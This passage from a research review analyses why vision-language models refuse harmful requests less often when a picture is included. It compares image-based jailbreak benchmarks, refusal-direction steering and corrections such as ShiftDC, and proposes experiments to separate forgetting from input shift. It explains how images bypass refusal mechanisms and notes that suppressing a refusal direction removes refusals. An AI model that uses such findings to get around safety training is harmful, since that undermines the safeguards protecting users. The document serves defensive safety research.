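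The penalty barely changed the unsafe rate on FigStep, which fell from 59.0% to 58.8%, and it changed the MM-SafetyBench result by less than 5 points. In both benchmarks the harmful content is in the picture, whereas in HADES it is in the typed request. Narrowing the gap seems to help the model refuse harmful text accompanied by a picture more than it helps the model refuse harmful pictures.

Another method in their comparison, MoCa, supports the same reading. Its developers designed it to improve the model's understanding of pictures, not its safety. It lowered the rate on the same HADES test to 50.8%, a slightly larger drop than the penalty achieved, but it also had little effect on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

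When Yang and colleagues applied the penalty in the second stage instead, the HADES rate fell only from 68.3% to 67%. Applying it to the first three layers or to the last layer lowered the rate to about 63% with real photographs but raised it slightly with HADES's artificial images. If only distance mattered, narrowing it anywhere should help, although these variants may not have narrowed it much.

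### What does "outside the range" mean?

Researchers mean several things when they say an input is outside the range of safety training, which affects what would count as evidence. The explanation can also become circular if the only sign that a picture is outside the range is that the model fails to refuse. Every failure would then be attributed to input shift, and the idea couldn't be used to predict which pictures will cause one.

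Distance between vectors avoids the circularity, because researchers can measure it before they test a model's safety. But it doesn't show direction, so a large distance could also mean a shift towards refusal.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, measured the direction in which pictures shift the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their hidden states. The training requests were all text, with captions in place of pictures, and the classifier was about 90% accurate on new text. On the same kinds of request with pictures, it classified about 70% of the harmful ones as safe, but only about 5% of the harmless ones as unsafe. This imbalance suggests that pictures shift the hidden states toward those of safe requests, rather than just adding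 noise.

They also compared the shift a picture causes with the direction from harmful to harmless text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. It was positive even for blank images. This suggests that in these two models, a picture tends to make a request resemble a harmless one, which is more specific than saying it makes the request unfamiliar.

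Wei, Li and colleagues dispute this reading. Zou and colleagues' examples include harmless-sounding questions whose harm is in the picture, so the model may have had trouble recognizing the harm. When the text was explicitly harmful, Wei, Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's hidden states for requests it answered were still easy to distinguish from those for harmless requests. A picture may therefore prevent refusal without making the request look harmless to the model.

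Mismatched generalization originally meant something closer to a lack of safety examples. On this view, an input is outside the range if safety training included nothing like it, regardless of its vectors. Whether it did is easy to check for LLaVA, whose training data is public, but not for most commercial models. Blank images make some models more cautious, which would also fit this view if those models' safety training included pictures.

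In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a blank image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive requests by 8 points in Qwen2-VL, 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL and 28 points in Qwen3-VL. All three models accept images, so the differences must come from how their developers built or trained them. New safety examples may be the cause, but each release also changed the image encoder and the pretraining data, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the modality gap.

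A lack of examples of refusing requests that include pictures cannot fully explain the older models' loss of safety. Xu and colleagues' training method and Yang and colleagues' penalty both made models safer with pictures without giving them such examples. Safety training on text can evidently carry over partly to pictures if the model represents the two more similarly.

The format of a request also affects how often models refuse, even when every request includes a picture. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared harmful questions about a picture with requests to locate something in it, a task called grounding. Five models refused an average of 62.9%, 75.9% and 43.8% of the questions on three benchmarks, but only 19.4%, 16.7% and 12.7% of the grounding requests. Every model refused grounding requests less often than questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious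 of the five, refused 86.0% of the questions on one benchmark but only 39.6% of the grounding requests.

Both kinds of request include a picture, so neither the picture's presence nor its distance from text can easily explain this difference. Safety examples with pictures may consist mostly of questions with written answers, and so not cover tasks where the normal answer is a location. One of the five models, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On one benchmark, its reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, yet it still gave a location in more than 99%.

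## Is the refusal mechanism erased or only bypassed?

If pictures only shift a request's hidden states away from those that trigger refusal, shifting them back should make the model refuse again. This should have no effect if vision-language training has erased the ability to refuse. Several groups have tested this by changing the hidden states of already trained vision-language models. The results rule out complete erasure in the models tested, but they are weaker evidence that nothing was lost.

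### Computing a refusal direction

Researchers start with two sets of text requests, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. At a chosen layer, they average the last-token hidden states of each set and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average of refused requests) − (average of answered requests).

Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction d, which has a length of 1.

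Suppose a hidden state consisted of only two numbers. Two refused requests are at (4, 6) and (6, 4), so their average is (5, 5). Two harmless requests are at (1, 2) and (3, 0), with an average of (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8). The position of any request h along this direction, measured from the average harmless request, is

position = (h − harmless average) · d.

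The average refused request has a position of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A harmful request with a picture might be at (8, −1), which gives a position of 6 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 2. If the model refuses only requests at position 3 or above, it will answer this one. Adding d moves the request to (8.6, −0.2), which is at position 3, so the model refuses it. Adding a vector of the same length at right angles to d, such as (0.8, −0.6), leaves the request at position 2.

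Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and refused requests differ from answered ones in many ways, such as length and vocabulary. A direction can therefore separate the two sets without affecting refusals, and showing that pictures move requests along that direction establishes only a correlation. If adding d to a harmless request makes the model refuse, while adding other vectors of the same length does not, that is evidence that d causes refusals. The reverse test also works in text models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in 2024 that suppressing a single direction removes refusals, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) builds on that finding.

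### Making models refuse harmless pictures

Zhang and colleagues ran the causal test in *MMALIGNER*. They computed d for each model from harmless text requests and harmful ones that the model refused. They then added d to the hidden states of 50 harmless requests with pictures. For comparison, they shifted the same hidden states by an equal amount in the opposite direction and at right angles to d.

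| Model | Refused after push towards refusal (%) | After opposite push (%) | After push at right angles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78 | 6 | 4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 68 | 8 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 82 | 0 | 0 |

The direction of the push matters as well as its size. The direction came from text alone, so the later layers of these models can still turn a text-derived signal into a refusal when a picture is present.

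The contrast with the controls is stronger evidence than the high refusal rates. To choose the size of the push, Zhang and colleagues took 20 harmless picture requests, found the smallest push that made the model refuse each one, and used the median. By definition, that push is enough for about half of the 20, so a refusal rate of around 50% on new requests would be unsurprising. They also instructed their judge to count a response as a refusal if it only describes the picture, so some of these refusals may be failures to do the task. But the control pushes could also have caused such failures, and they rarely did.

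### Where is the boundary?

Zhang and colleagues call this median push the refusal boundary, and they measured the share of harmful requests that lay beyond it. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share fell from 91.56% for text requests to 42.59% for requests with pictures. For Llama-3.2-Vision, it fell from 88.99% to 51.85%. For each of the two LLaVA models, it fell from about 32% to almost zero.

For picture requests, the share beyond the boundary is within about seven percentage points of each model's actual refusal rate. The match is looser for text requests, where the refusal rates of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision were 10 and 13 points below that share. Both models must therefore have answered some text requests on the refusal side of the boundary.

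Zhang and colleagues conclude that the boundary derived from text still works and that pictures leave harmful requests on the wrong side of it. But they took only the boundary's direction from text and estimated its threshold separately for pictures, using harmless requests with pictures as the starting point. This makes two different causes look the same.

Suppose requests fall on a scale where the model refuses anything at 3 or above, with harmless text requests at 0 and harmful ones at 5. If adding a picture lowers every request by 2.5, harmful requests end up at 2.5 and the model answers them. Researchers starting from harmless picture requests, now at −2.5, would need a push of 5.5 to reach the refusal boundary and would find harmful picture requests 5 away. They would get the same two distances if pictures left every request in place but raised the boundary from 3 to 5.5. The first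 case is input shift with an intact mechanism, while in the second the mechanism itself responds differently when there is a picture. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure text and picture requests from the same starting point.

With pictures, harmful requests also lay much closer to harmless ones along d than they did as text. A uniform shift cannot explain this, because lowering every position by the same amount would preserve the distance between them. One would expect a smaller distance if the model represented the harm in pictures more weakly.

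### Had the models understood the harm?

Zhang and colleagues had two commercial models compare the intent of each pair of requests, but the instructions included only the text of the picture version, not the picture. A typical example asks for the steps of an activity named at the bottom of the image, and the text alone does not identify the activity. The models' agreement therefore cannot show that the pictures conveyed the harm.

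Their second check, which sorted the open models' answers, is better evidence. Most answers addressed the harmful request, which would be difficult without reading the picture correctly. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, correctly repeated a phrase about installing hidden cameras in private spaces and then began to list the steps. But a model can engage with a request without recognising that it is harmful.

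*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports pilot tests in which the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture. The researchers then read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers. Half came from VLSBench, which pairs harmless wording with dangerous pictures, and half from SIUO, where only the combination of text and picture is dangerous.

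The model ignored the risky part of the picture in 37% of these failures and responded to it in the other 63%, but missed what it meant for safety. In one case it identified an object as a firearm and then gave advice about swapping its parts. Most of these answers would have passed the second check in *MMALIGNER*.

A model could represent a danger internally without mentioning it in its answer, so Xiao and colleagues also compared hidden states. They used pairs of requests with the same dangerous picture and the same underlying intent. In each pair, one request stated the harm in words and the other was worded innocently. Their hidden states had similar positions on an axis for general meaning, but that of the explicit request was much further towards refusal.

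Both requests contained the picture, but the explicit wording moved the model towards refusal, so the picture's presence alone did not prevent that shift. Therefore, when only the picture reveals the harm, weak recognition of that harm seems at least as good an explanation for the failure to refuse as a bypassed refusal mechanism.

Xiao and colleagues also report that harmful words received 16.23% of the model's attention to text, while harmful parts of pictures received only 2.98% of its attention to the image. This comparison is hard to interpret because a picture usually takes up many more positions than a short question, so each part of it would get a smaller share even if the model attended to harmful content equally well in both.

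### Removing the part that makes requests look safe

Zou and colleagues tried to undo the effect of pictures with a method called ShiftDC. The model first writes a caption for the picture. ShiftDC then compares the hidden state for the request with the picture to the hidden state for the same request with the caption instead:

m = h(picture) − h(caption).

It removes only the part of this shift that lies along the direction separating harmful from harmless text:

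corrected h = h(picture) − (m · d)d.

In the two-number example, suppose the caption version is at (6, 3), with a position of 4, and the picture version is at (8, −1), with a position of 2. The shift between them is m = (2, −4), so m · d = −2. The correction adds 2d, which moves the picture version to (9.2, 0.6). Its position is now 4, the same as the caption version's, but the rest of the shift remains, so the model can keep visual details that the caption omits.

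The match with the caption is no accident. Multiplying both sides of the formula by d gives

corrected h · d = h(picture) · d − m · d = h(caption) · d.

ShiftDC always moves the request's activation to the position on the safety direction that it would have if a caption replaced the picture. If refusals return, the model must still be able to refuse when a picture is present, and it must have extracted enough information from the picture to describe it. But the signal that the request is harmful comes from the text-only version.

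On the MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a scene with written words, ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average unsafe rate across 13 subjects from 70.5% to 43.6%. The average fell from 53% to 10% on the eight subjects that Zou and colleagues list separately, including fraud and physical harm. The overall figures imply that it barely changed on the other five, from about 98% to 97%. LLaVA also answered roughly 92% of requests on those five subjects when they were given as plain text.

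This is good evidence that the refusal mechanism was bypassed on the subjects that safety training on text covered. ShiftDC restored refusals on subjects where the model already refused text requests and did almost nothing on the others. It may also have made the model somewhat more cautious, since the 10% unsafe rate on the eight subjects is below the model's 22% on text.

Another result from Zou and colleagues suggests a loss of recognition. Their text classifier was about 90% accurate on new text, but classifiers trained and tested on picture requests reached only about 65%. If pictures had shifted all the requests without mixing them up, a classifier trained on their new positions should have done just as well.

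### Removing a shift at right angles to refusal

ShiftDC moves requests directly along the safety direction, so the increase in refusals is not very surprising. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They first computed a refusal direction from harmful text requests only, subtracting the average of those the model answered from the average of those it refused. Both sets were harmful, so the direction could not simply reflect the difference between dangerous and ordinary subjects.

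They then took 472 harmful requests in several formats and averaged the shift from the text versions to the others. From this average they removed everything that lay along the refusal direction. The remainder, g, is at right angles to refusal, and their correction subtracts some multiple λ of it:

corrected h = h − λg.

In the example, removing the refusal part of the shift (2, −4) leaves (3.2, −2.4). Subtracting this remainder from (8, −1) gives (4.8, 1.4), which is still at position 2. The correction therefore doesn't move the request closer to refusal at that layer, so any new refusal must depend on how later layers process the corrected state.

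Guo and colleagues also measured how well the refusal direction separates harmful requests that a model refuses from harmful requests that it answers. For each request, a is its average distance along the direction from the other requests in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The separability is the average of these scores. It is close to 1 when the groups are far apart, about 0 when they overlap, and negative when requests tend to be closer to the other group than to their own. For example, if refused requests are at positions 5 and 6 and answered ones at 1 and 2, the separability is about 0.75. If the refused ones are at 2 and 4 and the answered ones at 1 and 3, it is −0.25.

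To see how the shift affected separability, they compared only requests that had moved a similar distance along g. In all three models, separability fell and the unsafe rate rose as that distance increased. Subtracting g partly restored separability in the one model where they tested this. Stronger corrections generally lowered the unsafe rate in all three models, but very strong ones also damaged general ability.

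Their final method therefore adjusts the strength of the correction for each request. It makes a small trial correction and measures how far the request's representation then moves towards refusal in a later layer. Requests that move further get a larger correction. The table compares this method with ShiftDC and with a direct push along the refusal direction.

| Model | Test | Unsafe, uncorrected (%) | ShiftDC (%) | Guo and colleagues (%) | Direct push (%) |
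|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Omni-SafetyBench images | 82.1 | 53.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Omni-SafetyBench images | 86.4 | 70.7 | 30.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Omni-SafetyBench images | 83.8 | 54.1 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | MM-SafetyBench | 76.8 | 46.3 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | MM-SafetyBench | 69.8 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | MM-SafetyBench | 58.1 | 26.9 | 36.3 | 21.0 |

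The Omni-SafetyBench rates include only requests that a judge model decided the tested model had understood, so simple misreading should not explain them. The direct push usually produced the most refusals, but it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions about pictures, from 25.0% to 9.2%. With the correction by Guo and colleagues, accuracy was 25.4%.

The return of refusals is strong evidence that the refusal mechanism survived in a usable form, at least in Qwen2.5-Omni. The evidence is less consistent in the other models. MiniCPM's unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench fell by less than five points, and ShiftDC did better there and on Qwen3-Omni. The steady MMMU-Pro scores also provide little evidence about the correction itself in those two models, because image-and-text requests with a weak response to the trial receive no correction.

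The trial correction provides some evidence that the models recognise harm in pictures. Guo and colleagues could distinguish harmful from harmless image-and-text requests with 93% to 100% accuracy using only the response to the correction. However, the harmless examples were ordinary questions, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects would be much harder to separate from harmful ones. Their cut-offs are also all below zero, so a request can count as recovering even if the trial correction moved it slightly away from refusal, as long as harmless requests moved further.

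A more serious doubt is that Guo and colleagues estimated g from harmful requests only. If the models represent harm more weakly in pictures than in text, g may include part of that weakening, and subtracting g would restore the missing signal. This could happen even though g is at right angles to refusal, because language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, according to research by Zhao and colleagues that D'Incà and colleagues cite. Estimating g from harmless requests instead would be a cleaner test.

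### Text directions that refuse too much

D'Incà and colleagues asked models to caption safe and unsafe pictures while strengthening the hidden state's component along a refusal direction derived from text. At most layers, this caused more refusals of unsafe pictures than of safe ones, so the direction carried over from text to pictures. But it often made the models refuse safe pictures too. When applied at one layer of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of them.

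In Gemma 3, the hidden states for safe and unsafe pictures both pointed strongly along the refusal direction, so strengthening that component pushed both towards refusal. This seems to contradict Zou and colleagues' finding that pictures make requests look safer, but the two groups used different baselines. Zou and colleagues compared pictures with their captions, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the hidden state's direction from zero. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe pictures, so pointing along the refusal direction is not enough to cause a refusal.

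They averaged the hidden states for plain images of random colours and subtracted that average from every picture's hidden state to remove the shared component. They then steered the model towards refusing a request only if the remaining hidden state already pointed towards refusal. The table gives the percentages of safe and unsafe pictures that three models refused to caption.

| Model | No steering, safe / unsafe (%) | Full method, safe / unsafe (%) | Without subtracting the average, safe / unsafe (%) |
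|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 / 18.2 | 1.3 / 43.3 | 4.0 / 26.4 |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 7.3 / 68.1 | 99.2 / 97.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.5 / 11.2 | 10.3 / 70.4 | 63.9 / 72.8 |

This is better evidence of recognition than a forced refusal. Plain coloured images contain nothing harmful, so subtracting their average cannot add information about which photographs are dangerous. That information must already have been in the hidden states, in a form that a direction learned from text could detect. The gap was widest in Qwen3-VL, which refused 78.5% of unsafe pictures and 2.2% of safe ones with the full method, compared with 14.2% and 0.1% without steering.

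Captioning safe photographs is an easy test of excessive caution. With the full method, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of them, but its accuracy on MMMU, another test of academic questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals of harmless questions. Danger is also easier to recognise when the picture itself is unsafe than when the danger depends on the question.

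### Transferring the signal from harmful text

Xiao and colleagues studied these harder cases. They took a model's average hidden state for harmful text requests it had refused, subtracted the average for risky picture requests it had answered, and added the difference to the hidden states of new requests. Adding it in the layers with the strongest effect on refusal, roughly 19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B, made the model more inclined to refuse both risky and harmless requests. Adding it just before those layers, at layer 16, had a much larger effect on risky requests than on harmless ones.

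The early layers are more informative. Each request received the same added vector, so the vector alone could not have separated risky requests from harmless ones. Later layers must have responded to a difference that was already there. That difference might have been the risk itself or just the subject, since the harmless requests were ordinary questions about pictures.

Adding the early direction lowered Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate on SIUO from 46.70% to 25.14%, with only a slight drop on MME, a general vision test. Gemma 3 12B's rate fell from 68.86% to 11.37%, but its MME score dropped by about 5%. Xiao and colleagues then trained the direction further to reduce its effect on harmless requests. With the trained version, the share of Qwen3-VL's SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88%, so the model was not just refusing more. The untrained direction is better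 evidence of what the model had kept, because training could have added something new.

ShiftDC did not reliably help with these requests. It lowered Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate on SIUO only to 42.51%, and it raised the rate from 56.68% to 86.49% on another set of requests whose text and pictures are each harmless alone. ShiftDC moves a request to the position it would have if a caption replaced the picture. If neither the caption nor the question sounds dangerous, that position may be no closer to refusal, because the text version may not trigger the model's text safety training either.

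### What a surviving direction cannot show

Forcing a refusal tests only the last part of the process, producing the refusal itself. Zhang and colleagues intervened late in each model, at layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL, when the model has probably finished most of its interpretation of the request. The requests were also harmless, so the models had no harm to recognise. A model that could no longer recognise danger in pictures could pass this test as easily as one that still could.

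A model's ability to refuse is weak evidence that its original safety training survived. Qi and colleagues made language models with no safety training refuse most harmful requests just by supplying the opening words of a refusal. To show that a refusal direction is left over from safety training, researchers would also need to test the same steering on a model that never had safety training.

The refusal direction can also stay the same when a model has forgotten much of its safety training. Suppose the difference between the model's representations of refused and harmless text was (3, 4) in the original backbone and is (1.5, 2) after vision-language training. The distance between the two groups has halved, and the model may now answer requests it used to refuse by a small margin. But the direction is unchanged, because dividing each difference by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) both times.

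The choice of examples can hide a loss in the same way. Zhang and colleagues computed the direction only from harmful text requests that the finished model still refused, which were about 42% of the set for LLaVA-1.5. If vision-language training had removed half of the backbone's refusals, the remaining half would still have produced a direction, and pushing along it might still have worked.

All the directions in these experiments came from models that had already completed vision-language training. Like Liu and colleagues' text-only tests, the experiments therefore cannot show how much that training weakened refusals or the recognition of harm.

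## Experiments that could separate the explanations

The steering experiments all started from finished models, so they could not measure what vision-language training had changed. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same harmful requests to the backbone with its original weights and with its weights after vision-language training, each with and without a picture.

### The four-cell comparison

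Let U(weights, input) be the unsafe rate for one combination of weights and input. The four rates define three effects:

forgetting effect = U(trained, text) − U(original, text)

input effect = U(original, image) − U(original, text)

interaction = U(trained, image) − U(trained, text) − U(original, image) + U(original, text).

Adding the three cancels U(trained, text) and U(original, image) and leaves U(trained, image) − U(original, text), which is the total loss of safety.

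Suppose a backbone answers 5% of harmful text requests and 35% of the same requests when a picture is added. After vision-language training, the rates rise to 20% and 70%. The forgetting effect is 20 − 5 = 15 points, the input effect is 35 − 5 = 30 points, and the interaction is 70 − 20 − 35 + 5 = 20 points. These add up to the total loss of 65 points.

Those last 20 points appear only when the trained weights and a picture are combined. A model that had learned to answer whenever the input includes a picture would have a large interaction and perhaps no forgetting effect. A negative interaction could mean that training had brought pictures closer to text.

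A negative interaction could also be an artefact of the scale, because an unsafe rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the original rate is 5%, training alone raises it to 50%, and a picture alone raises it to 70%. Adding the two increases would give 115%. If each change instead multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by a fixed factor, the expected rate with both is about 98%. The interaction is then about −17 percentage points, even though neither change affects what the other does to the odds. When rates are high, researchers should therefore report the interaction on both the percentage-point and odds scales.

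Shallow alignment has no term of its own in this comparison and needs separate tests.

### What published results fill in

Existing studies supply some of the cells. The table gives unsafe rates, with Xu and colleagues' scores converted.

| Study and model | Original, text (%) | Trained, text (%) | Original, image (%) | Trained, image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Llama-2-Chat | 10.4 | 54.4 | Not measured | 96.2, on other requests |
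| Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Not measured | 1.91 | Not measured | 56.87, with a blank image |
| Xu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6, gun scenes | 47.5 | 48.1 | Not measured | 98.1 |

The 44-point forgetting effect in the first row is sound because the requests and the judge were the same before and after training. Subtracting 54.4 from 96.2 does not give a reliable effect size because the two rates come from different benchmarks. The text rate comes from SorryBench and WildJailbreak, and the image rate comes from MM-SafetyBench, SIUO and FigStep.

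Even with matched requests, the 41.8-point difference would combine the input effect and the interaction. If the original Llama-2-Chat answered 10.4% of requests that included pictures, the input effect would be zero and the interaction would be 41.8 points. If it answered 96.2%, the input effect would be 85.8 points and the interaction would be −44 points. The published rates are consistent with either case.

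In the second row, 1.91% can be subtracted from 56.87% because only the blank image changed. But both rates come from the finished model, so the 55-point difference again combines the input effect and the interaction. Adding it to the 44 points from the first row would be meaningless, because LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on text requests was 58.7% with the set Lee and colleagues used and 1.91% with the set Liu and colleagues used.

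The third row comes closest to a complete comparison, because the captions and the pictures have the same content. Its forgetting effect is about half a point, and the other two terms add up to 50. But these requests are for descriptions of guns, so the result may not apply to requests for dangerous instructions.

### The missing cell

No study in the table tested the original backbone with images. The projector from LLaVA's first training stage would work with that backbone, but Yang and colleagues tested safety only after the second stage because models need that stage to respond meaningfully.

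Researchers could get around this by continuing to train the projector on image instructions while the backbone stays frozen. They could also use a LoRA version of LLaVA and vary the correction to the language weights from zero to full strength, to see whether text and image safety decline together. In either case, they would have to check that the model still answered harmless questions about the same pictures.

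Some released models already nearly fit this cell. InstructBLIP's developers trained only the module that connects the image encoder to the language model. Meta trained Llama-3.2-Vision's image encoder and extra attention layers, and left the language weights unchanged. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can compare them with the original language models' weights. If the language weights match, forgetting can't explain any loss of safety training.

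Both models still have a safety gap. On gun scenes, InstructBLIP's unsafe rate was 60.7% with captions and 99.3% with pictures, a gap of 38.5 points. Zhang and colleagues' two measurements of Llama-3.2-Vision's gap were 15 and 27 points. A substantial gap can therefore occur without forgetting.

InstructBLIP's text results differed slightly from those of its listed backbone, by up to 2.5 points on one subject, although identical weights should give nearly identical results. Xu and colleagues list the backbone as Vicuna-7B v1.5, which came out after InstructBLIP, so they probably tested a different version from the one InstructBLIP was built on. This mismatch does not affect the comparison between captions and pictures, which uses InstructBLIP alone.

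BLIP-2, whose language model was also frozen, gave non-toxic responses to at most 1.2% of the harmful pictures on any subject. LLaVA-1.5, whose developers trained the language weights, averaged about 0.7%. Freezing evidently did not protect BLIP-2, but both rates are so close to zero that the comparison cannot show whether training the language weights would have made it less safe.

Training can still affect a model's behavior when the backbone is frozen. The connecting module learns to produce vectors that lead to helpful answers, and those vectors could act like a hidden instruction to comply. Tang and colleagues used a few trained vectors to make LLaVA refuse nearly all harmful requests, which shows how strong their effect can be. A connecting module trained only on captions would have less opportunity to learn an instruction to comply, which is another reason to test models after the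 first stage.

If forgetting adds to the loss in ordinary models, repairing the projector should close more of the gap in a model whose language model is kept frozen. Yang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. MiniGPT-4, which has a frozen language model, had an unsafe rate of 55.7% on HADES requests with real photographs. Their penalty on the distance between image and text vectors lowered the rate to 38.3%, closing 59% of the gap to Vicuna's text rate, compared with 39% for LLaVA. But two models are too few for a firm conclusion, and Yang and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on incomplete data, after which it could not follow the instructions in two other benchmarks.

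### Do text and image safety fail separately?

Lee and colleagues came closest to separating the causes within one model. They froze different groups of layers in Llama-2-Chat during vision-language training. In another version, they trained every layer but mixed VLGuard's image refusals into the training data.

| Version | Unsafe on text (%) | Unsafe on images (%) | Accuracy on harmless picture questions (%) |
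|---|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| Layers 0–5 frozen | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| Layers 6–14 frozen | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| Layers 15–31 frozen | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |
| Image refusals mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 64.1 |

Freezing the "safety layers" (6 to 14) helped mainly on text, while mixing image refusals into the training data helped mainly on images. This suggests that models may lose safety on text and on images for different reasons.

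The strongest part of this argument is that the two versions ranked in opposite orders on text and images. The model with frozen safety layers was slightly safer on text than the one with image refusals (41.3% compared with 44.8%), but far less safe on images (91.5% compared with 3.1%). If a single quantity, such as general willingness to answer, determined both rates, the model that was safer on text would also have been safer on images. The same pattern appeared with Vicuna as the backbone, where the rates were 47.6% on text and 93.7% on images with frozen safety layers, and 51.1% on text and 8.0% on images with image refusals.

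However, the text differences are only about 3.5 points, and Lee and colleagues report two different starting rates for Llama, which suggests that results vary between runs. Chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern was repeated with Vicuna.

The claim that freezing helped mainly on text is weaker, because it depends on how the improvement is measured. Safe responses rose by 17.3 points on text and 5.8 on images. But the image rate more than tripled, from 2.7% to 8.5%, while the text rate rose by less than half, from 41.4% to 58.7%. Freezing also cut the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of 3.3 on images and 2.0 on text. The frozen layers may have protected refusal on both, with the model still too far from refusing most image requests for the protection to show.

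The text and image tests also differ in the kinds of request they contain, as well as in whether they include a picture. Image refusals cut the unsafe rate by only a sixth on WildJailbreak's often disguised requests, from 58.1% to 48.6%, but by two-fifths on SorryBench's more direct ones, from 26.2% to 15.8%. On images, they cut the rate to zero on FigStep and 0.4% on MM-SafetyBench but left it at 39.5% on SIUO, which supplied only about 7% of the image requests. Some of the apparent difference between text and images may therefore come from how familiar the kinds of request were.

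A successful repair also doesn't show what caused the safety loss, since the model may just have learned to refuse certain picture formats. When Lee and colleagues gave a model the same image refusal examples after vision-language training instead of during it, the unsafe rate fell to 0.7% on both text and images. Image examples can therefore repair text refusals too, though this model also refused 73.2% of XSTest's harmless questions.

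The results are good evidence that at least two things influence safety on these tests, but weaker evidence that those things are forgetting and input shift. Repeating both interventions with the same requests, presented once as text and once with pictures, would remove the largest doubt.

### Tests for shallowness

To find out whether shallow alignment makes the loss worse, researchers could deepen a backbone's alignment before it learns to use images. Qi and colleagues have already deepened a model's alignment with 256 examples in which the response opens harmfully and then returns to refusing. One copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat would be trained on these examples, and a control copy would be trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so that extra safety training alone could not explain a difference between them. Both copies would then go through the same vision-language training and the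 four-cell comparison.

Deeper alignment may help, because Qi and colleagues found that their deepened model lost less safety than the original when they trained it on harmless text tasks. The deepened model remained vulnerable to training on harmful examples, but vision-language training is much closer to training on harmless tasks.

A related test would protect the opening words during vision-language training itself. Qi and colleagues' penalty multiplies the gradient at position t by

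w = 2σ(β × ln[P_aligned(token) / P_current(token)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the protection. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 5% to 50%. With β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, w is about 0.02, so further training on that token has almost stopped. With β = 0.1, the setting for later tokens, w is about 0.89.

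The penalty would probably interfere with learning to use images. LLaVA's training data includes many answers of a word or two, so the opening that the penalty protects would often be the whole answer. Even in text-only training on maths problems, the penalty lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Researchers could also measure where in an answer a picture makes a difference. The KL divergence that Qi and colleagues used to compare two models at each position could also compare one model with itself:

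D(k) = Σ P_text(v) × ln[P_text(v) / P_picture(v)],

where both distributions follow the same harmful request and partial answer. A high value shows only that the picture changed the model's predictions, so researchers would also have to track the probability of returning to a refusal. Harmless requests would provide a baseline, since pictures change ordinary answers too. *SAVeR²* used a similar control and found that its safety training changed the model's predictions much less on general questions than on safety questions.

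The last test counts the examples a model needs to relearn refusals. Earlier repair experiments could not tell recovery from learning afresh because they lacked a comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse. Researchers could give an unaligned base model the same vision-language training and count how many refusals each model needs to reach, say, a 10% unsafe rate. The saving is

1 − (examples for the once-aligned model / examples for the never-aligned model).

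If the once-aligned model needs 10 examples and the other needs 40, the saving is 75%, which would suggest that much of the original safety training survived. A saving near zero would suggest that it was lost. One or two refusals may be enough for both models, so the experiment should use a low learning rate and count training steps as well as examples. It should also test subjects that the examples did not cover.

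| Test | Shallow alignment | Forgetting | Input shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepen the backbone's alignment first | Total loss shrinks | Text loss stays about the same | Safety gap stays about the same |
| Compare answers token by token with and without a picture | Large difference in the first few tokens, little later | Little difference related to refusal | Difference continues into the answer |
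| Count the text refusals needed for repair | Few, since only the opening has to change | Large saving if refusals are hidden, none if erased | Text refusals do little for image requests |

These predictions assume that only one explanation applies. If a backbone is shallowly aligned and images also shift its hidden states, the token-by-token test would show a difference only in the first few tokens of the response, because safety training had little effect on later tokens to begin with.

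An experiment by Li and colleagues gives an early indication that alignment depth varies among vision-language models. They searched ten models for individual neurons that raise the probability of starting an answer with a refusal. To confirm each one, they replaced the neuron's activation with its average value on safe requests and measured the effect on the first token. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total.

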